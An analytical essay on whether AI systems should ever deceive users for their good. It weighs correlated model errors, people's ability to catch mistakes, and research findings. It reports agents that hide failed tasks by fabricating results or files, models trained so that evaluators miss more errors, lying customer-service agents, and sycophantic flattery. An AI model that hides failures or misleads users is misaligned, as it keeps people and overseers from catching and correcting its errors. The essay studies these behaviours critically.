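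The outcomes were already known when the models made their forecasts, so the models may have learned some of them in training. Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Leaving these out raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. This is reassuring, though the filter would miss a question whose answer only one of the models had learned.

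Bad luck also contributes to the correlation. If two sensible forecasters each give an event a 20 per cent chance and it happens, both are wrong by 0.8 in the same direction, though neither reasoned badly. Spiro reports that the errors of people in crowds typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, and comparing the two results is fair only if both sets of questions were about equally unpredictable.

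Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' biases, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they were also moving towards the outcomes. After accounting for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because the test had about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The community was also much more accurate than any of the three models, so its members had little reason to copy them.

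Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters tended to make mistakes on the same kinds of question as the models. Both overestimated the chance of "yes" most on questions about technology. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from what people had written. The comparison covers just five categories of question, so it is only suggestive.

If Spiro is right, an informed person may also be a poor check on a model's biases. A model might exaggerate how often investors panic because newspapers do, and Martin may read the same newspapers. But Martin also had a letter from his employer that was not in any model's training data, so a second model would lack that information too, however different it was from the first. The developer could let the second model read Martin's letters, but the developer would need his permission, and he might reasonably ask why.

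### How many independent judges a group is worth

Suppose n judges each estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance v, a measure of how widely the errors spread around their average, and any two judges' errors have the same correlation r. The sum of their errors then has variance nv + n(n − 1)rv. To get the variance of the average error, divide by n²:

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

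The average error of m independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With three models and r = 0.78, m is 3/2.56, or about 1.2. (Spiro gives about 1.3.) Adding more models hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/r. A hundred models with the same correlation would still count as fewer than 1.3. Three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would count as about 2.1, and a hundred such people as about 4.8.

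The formula applies only to averages, and real judges rarely have exactly equal variances and correlations. It also leaves out any error that all the judges make on every question. Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes" by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts, or those of a hundred similar models, would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

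A checker that can stop a decision does a different job from one whose estimate goes into an average. Suppose each of two models is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and a mistake goes through only when both are wrong. This happens in 1 case in 100 if their errors are independent, but in about 8 in 100 if their errors have a correlation of 0.78. At that correlation, the second model catches only about two in ten of the first model's mistakes, while an independent one would catch nine.

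A model that catches two in ten mistakes can let through more errors than the people in the earlier example, who caught one in twenty, because a model that shares a flaw is likely to miss it every time. Suppose the checking model has an 80 per cent chance of sharing any flaw in the first model, and otherwise catches it at the first decision. If it shares the flaw, all 1,000 wrong decisions go through, so the expected number of errors is 80. With the people it was 1.9, because the next person might notice what the last one had missed. A developer can use both people and a second model, and the second model may well catch random slips that no user would notice.

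### People share mistakes too

Anna's policy of keeping clients calm was a systematic error, and whole professions can make the same one. A cancer patient in Chicago in 1961 who doubted his doctor's reassurance could have seen another doctor, but most doctors Oken surveyed preferred secrecy too. They had similar training and probably similar fears. AI systems therefore differ from people in how widely and how closely they share mistakes. A thousand doctors with the same bad policy may do more harm than a model few people use.

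The people affected by a decision can also share a blind spot. If a model praises every business plan it is shown, the people with the worst plans may be the least likely to complain. If nobody would ever notice half of the possible flaws in the earlier example, the expected number of errors in the systematic case would be about 51 instead of 1.9. Letting people object would still prevent nearly half of the errors, but the original example overstates the benefit in such cases.

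Systematic flaws can also be easier to find before they do any harm. Before releasing a model, a developer can describe a thousand invented clients to it and read its answers. If the model would mislead everyone within a year of retirement, one invented client that close to retirement could be enough to reveal the problem. The flaws are also quicker to fix, because one update can change every copy of a model, while the medical profession had to change its policy doctor by doctor.

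Suppose testing reduces the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Deceiving people then adds about 10 expected errors rather than 98. That is still twice as many as in the random case, but the difference is no longer large. For a simple task that a developer can test thoroughly, the argument from error may be hardly any stronger for an AI system than for a person.

Testing is less likely to catch a mistake that depends on something the tester didn't think of. A tester who invents a sixty-three-year-old client with a falling pension fund may not think to give him a job offer that he hasn't told the system about. Real clients know their own circumstances, and can mention details like this if they know what the system is deciding. The case for honesty is therefore strongest when a model makes a long series of decisions that depend on people's private circumstances, and its developer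 can act on their complaints between decisions.

### The reasons that developers give

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its overview gives three general goals: releasing models step by step in a way that empowers people, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage. A mistake that a model repeats across many conversations could cause serious harm, but the goals don't specifically mention such mistakes or connect them with honesty. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Whatever OpenAI's reason for adding it, people who know what a system can't do are better able to catch its mistakes.

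Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a gift. Nor should it create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which would rule out Anna's ten-year chart. But it may decline to share things. For example, a patient may want to talk about her diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to work, and Claude may need to find out gently what she wants to know.

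The constitution's section on honesty mostly gives reasons about trust. Anthropic argues that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems say about themselves and the world. Because Claude talks to so many people, it is also in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems right in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. This is Mill's worry about trust on a larger scale. Anthropic also warns that Claude could have an outsized effect on society by nudging people towards its own views, and could make everyone's views more alike. That concern is closer to the argument from error, though it would apply even if Claude's views were correct.

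Anthropic discusses shared mistakes more directly when it considers whether Claude should act on its own. If Claude finds evidence that a company using it is committing fraud, Anthropic wants it to be very cautious about taking drastic action, partly because Claude's errors may "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and be harder to correct. Anthropic offers this as a reason against acting alone, not for honesty. But a model that deceives someone for her own good is also acting alone on a judgement she cannot check, so the same reason seems to apply.

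In its section on safety, Anthropic says that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the model being aware of it, so people need to be able to notice and correct such problems. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to deceive or manipulate those it works for, including Anthropic itself, the companies that build products on Claude, and their users. It says its main concern is its own ability to oversee and correct the model. But Anthropic would often need users to report mistakes that depend on their private circumstances, and a user whom Claude had deceived might not know there was anything to report.

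## Whether people can catch an AI system's mistakes

Users' reports can correct a shared flaw only if some users notice it. The argument from error therefore depends on how well people check a system that is open with them, and on how much worse they do when it misleads them.

### Checking an open system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The experiments measured how well people and an AI system each did a task alone, and how well they did it together. In over 95 per cent of the combinations, a person saw the system's answer and then made the final decision, much as an informed user would.

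Across 370 comparisons, people working with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. That loss was 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. On tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, they instead gained 0.19, though with only 34 comparisons this could be due to chance.

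Whether people or the AI system did the task better mattered more. When people were more accurate, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46. When the system was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than a system are also better at telling when to trust it. They describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the system was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people who saw the system's answers 69 per cent. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the system was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with its help.

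So in every hundred reviews, people spoiled four more of the system's answers than they corrected. For instance, they might have corrected 6 of its 27 mistakes and overturned 10 of its 73 right answers. With the birds, they corrected 17 more than they spoiled. The check on the hotel reviews could still have been worth having if letting a mistake through did twice as much harm as rejecting a right answer, because correcting 6 answers would then prevent more harm than spoiling 10 would cause.

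Most of the systems in those experiments were not chatbots, and all of them are now old. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 experiments allowed a comparison with whichever of the two did better alone, and in those the combinations did worse by 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed eight unusual experiments.

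The encouraging result from the earlier analysis does not clearly recur, as working with an AI system no longer improved people's results by a wide margin when they were better than the system. This comparison is exploratory, and AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check 30 more. They warn that models from different companies may make similar errors, so the second check is less reliable than it seems.

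These experiments mostly measured skill. The people judging hotel reviews saw the review and the system's prediction, sometimes with a note on how accurate the system was. Unlike Martin, they had no letter from an employer that would have changed the answer.

### What misleading does to the check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people caught a model's mistakes before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, this can reward the model for sounding right.

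In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model was correct, and they could run it on their own examples. The researchers trained the passage model in two ways, using either judgements of similar arguments or the general preferences of chatbot users. They trained the programming model to pass the simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to run simple tests.

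| Task and training | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong answers caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. The trained passage model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people thought to run. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy.

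A fall this large can decide whether a check is worth having. Suppose Anna is wrong 10 per cent of the time and Martin, when he knows the facts, rejects a fifth of her right plans. At the earlier stakes, those rejections cost him £1,800 on average. He would prevent losses of £2,950 if he caught 59 per cent of her mistakes, but only £1,750 if he caught 35 per cent. Anyone who measured his performance at the lower rate would conclude that he was better off without a say, though he judged badly only because somebody had misled him.

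Wen and colleagues used a standard training method and did not intend the models to mislead people, so this is not deception in the sense that matters for the argument. It is still relevant, because a false belief makes a person worse at catching mistakes whether or not anyone intended her to have it.

Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. When they restored the passages and used a newer language model, training raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

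Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept that training on people's approval can encourage a model to mislead them. Their criticism weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading models, but the original study's evaluators still missed more mistakes when they read the more persuasive answers. Those evaluators knew to look for mistakes and had the passage in front of them, whereas Martin did not know there was anything to look for, so his catch rate would have fallen further than theirs.

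Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) misled people on purpose in another experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They used GPT-3, an early language model, to write honest and deceptive explanations of why statements were true or false. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a five-point scale, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their ratings. About half of them saw an explanation with each verdict.

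A false verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by about 0.3 and 0.7 points. Deceptive explanations moved people's ratings more than honest ones did, though people who already had the right answer had less room to move towards it. When a false headline came with a deceptive explanation, participants who said they knew a lot about the headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it.

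People were less likely to believe a false headline if the explanation did not logically support it. Martin might likewise have noticed that ten years of growth is weak evidence about what happened in March. But he would have had to examine the chart as an argument, and he thought Anna was simply answering his question.

Danry and colleagues deceived participants to study misinformation, not for the participants' own good, and told everyone afterwards that some of the explanations had been deceptive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also studied deception that wasn't meant to help the people deceived. It tested AI customer-service agents that had an incentive to lie about things they demonstrably knew. Customers' initial trust in an agent had little effect on how often it lied, but strongly affected whether they detected the lies.

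### Models that shade the truth to be kind

Researchers have done much less work on language models that mislead people to help them, perhaps partly because of how they define deception. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), counts a system as deceptive if it causes a false belief that leads someone to act in a way that benefits the system, and does not require any intention. This definition leaves out most lies that help only the person deceived, although it might include them if the system's objective was to help that person.

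The closest evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which appeared in Nature in 2026, according to Ars Technica's *AI models that consider user's feeling are more likely to make errors* (2026). Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the models' side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

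The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. So the warm models were least reliable with some of the people who most needed correcting, such as a frightened woman who has misread her test results and tells the model what she thinks they mean.

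The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had probably not just forgotten the answers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that models trained to sound colder kept or improved their accuracy, which suggests that warmth caused the mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues had asked only for a change of style and did not intend the mistakes. The study does not establish whether the models represented the right answer internally while giving the wrong one.

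Flattery also puts kindness ahead of the truth. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports on a study in Science, led by the computer scientist Myra Cheng, in which 11 leading models justified users' behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. According to Stanford (2026), participants in the study rated flattering and unflattering AI as equally objective. The models seldom told users outright that they were right, and tended to phrase their support in neutral, academic language. The senior author, Dan Jurafsky, said that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. People who haven't noticed an effect can't easily complain about it. The flattery does not seem to have been a deliberate policy either.

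A company can also have selfish reasons for a lie that feels kind. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) presents a mathematical model of emotional-support chatbots. The chatbot does best by telling the truth to users who need support and sometimes telling users who are fine that they need it too, because this keeps them talking. More sceptical users get more honest answers. The lies do not reduce users' expected gain in the model, but the model assumes how much users gain from talking to a chatbot. A real company would have to find this out, and the users it had misled would be unreliable sources.

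Some models endorse well-meant lies when researchers ask about them. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which tested whether models' moral views are consistent, quotes one answer saying that a compassionate lie to a patient with dementia can be morally justified and another recommending a gentle kind of honesty instead. What a model says about a case may differ from what it would do in that situation. Models may also misunderstand the kind motives behind white lies. In *TactfulToM* (2025), models were much worse at identifying those motives when they had to explain them in their own words than when they could pick from a list.

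These studies suggest that training a model to please or comfort people can make it mislead them without anyone deciding that they would be better off with a false belief. None of the studies found a model making that decision and then deceiving someone, as Anna did.

People can soften the truth without misleading anyone. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) compares language models with people in an earlier experiment, who described things such as a cake that deserved only one star. People who wanted to be both kind and informative tended to call it "not amazing". A baker who hears this can still ask what was wrong with the cake.

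### When the system is usually right

All of this assumes that people's objections do more good than harm. That may stop being true as AI systems come to judge better than people do. Suppose a pension system is wrong about only one client in a hundred. Its remaining mistakes are subtle, so clients who know the facts catch only 30 per cent of them. They also reject 20 per cent of its right plans because they can't follow its reasoning. On the earlier stakes, clients who can stop a plan prevent an average loss of £150 each and give up an average gain of £1,980. If the system improves further, the prevented loss will shrink and the lost gain may grow. Adults would then be in much the same position as the small child in the self-driving car.

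The evidence from 2026 supports this objection. In the experiments that *AutoAnalysis* covers, AI systems working alone beat people working alone on tasks that involved choosing between options, and did about as well on creative ones. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the models in it are probably weaker than the best ones now in use. Doctors and other professionals also took part in the experiments of the earlier meta-analysis, so the objection isn't only about careless users.

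But as with Anna's plans, false vetoes are a reason not to let people overrule the system, not a reason to deceive them. For example, a hospital could tell a patient that its system put her near the end of the queue for a scan because her symptoms are mild. She could not move herself up, but she could report that her symptoms got much worse last night.

This solution is not available when the decision belongs to the person. Martin can sell his pension without the system's approval, so the system can prevent a mistaken sale only by persuading him, withholding the figures or deceiving him. Persuasion should become easier as systems improve, since a system with good reasons can give them. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI systems that explained their answers, though the 2024 analysis found no such benefit. However, Danry and colleagues found that an explanation can persuade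 people whether or not the answer is right. Such an explanation would lead people to reject fewer right plans but also to catch fewer mistakes.

So the objection keeps its full force where a person controls the decision and honest persuasion fails. Defenders of honesty have three replies.

### Where the system's record comes from

First, nobody can simply assume a system is wrong only one time in a hundred. People trust a system because of its record, and deception can falsify the record. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, built on 11 popular language models. When the agents could not do what the user had asked, they typically hid the failure by guessing results, using a different source from the one requested or fabricating files. Instructions to behave better helped only a little. A company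 that counted apparently completed tasks would overestimate these agents, just as Anna overestimated herself by counting complaints, although the agents' deception was not well-meant.

The reply works only where the record depends on the people the system deceives. A hospital can compare a system's reading of a scan with a later biopsy, whatever anyone told the patient. A developer can compare a market forecast with what the market did. Deceiving clients would not have inflated a reputation earned through such checks.

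Still, a good record on one question doesn't show that a system is good at another. A system may forecast markets very well without being good at predicting which clients will panic, or what a client would do with bad news. To find out whether the system was right to keep the truth from Martin, somebody would have to learn what he would have done if he had known it, and he is the best source for that.

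Even so, this reply only casts doubt on whether we know that the system is reliable. If the system is in fact more reliable than Martin on the matter, the reply gives no further reason to tell him the truth.

### What people know about themselves

The second reply is that people still know their own circumstances and wishes best. *ContextAdapt* (2026) includes a test case in which a patient asks whether an operation will affect her return to a physically demanding job she loves. It probably will, by more than she hopes, and the test counts saying so directly as correct. A system may predict her strength after the operation much better than she can. But she may know that her employer wants someone to train new staff, or that she would rather work one more year before having the operation.

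The experiments give this reply some support. In the 2024 analysis, people improved on an AI system when they were better than it at the task, and a patient is presumably better than a system at describing her own job. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations also did better when people and AI systems handled different parts of a task. A patient and a system would divide the task this way if she supplied the facts about her life and it supplied the medical forecast. But other differences between the experiments could explain the *AutoAnalysis* result, and neither analysis tested private knowledge directly.

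The reply is weaker than it appears, because a system could learn many private facts without telling anyone the truth. It could ask Martin whether anything had changed at work, as Anna could have done. With his permission, it could read his email and find the letter from his employer. A system that asked good questions and remembered every answer might miss very few such facts.

A person's wishes are harder to collect in advance. The patient may not know whether she would postpone the operation until she learns what she would lose, so the system can't find her answer in her email. If she is told that she will recover fully, she will never have to decide. A system could try to predict her choice, and might one day do it well. For now, this reply holds whenever the system is better than the person at only part of the decision, such as forecasting, but it fails if the system is also better at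 judging her circumstances and what she would want.

### A flaw in a reliable system

The third reply is that, although the system is better on average, its few mistakes may all have the same cause. A pension system that is wrong about one client in a hundred might be wrong about every client with an unanswered job offer. A client who objects could then reveal a flaw that affects thousands of others.

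Telling clients the truth is worth the mistaken objections only if the system has enough clients. In the earlier example, each client who knows the truth loses £1,830 more by rejecting right plans than he saves by stopping wrong ones. On average, the developer must tell 333 clients the truth before one catches the flaw, at a total cost of about £610,000. Fixing the flaw then saves £500 per client compared with deceiving everyone and leaving it in place, so the developer recovers the cost after another 1,220 clients.

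An adviser with fifty clients would never make up the loss from being honest, but a system with a million clients would do so almost at once. Even if the flaw affected only one client in a thousand, the system would make up the loss after about 132,000 more clients. A system that advises many people therefore has a stronger reason to be honest than an equally accurate human adviser.

This example, like the earlier one of 1,000 decisions, assumes that the developer acts on the first sound report and can fix the flaw. It also assumes that one flaw causes all the mistakes, that testing has not already found it, and that somebody can tell the one sound objection from about 66 mistaken ones.

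These numbers would justify telling the truth to only a sample of clients and deceiving the rest, at least until the clients in the sample mentioned the fall in the fund to the others. The others would then have reason to doubt whatever the system told them, including when it told them not to panic.

Only this reply still holds if the system is more reliable about the whole decision, including private circumstances, because it does not depend on the system being less reliable. But it does not cover every case. The argument from error gives little reason to object if such a system deceives one person about something that will not come up again, and she would probably have missed any mistake.
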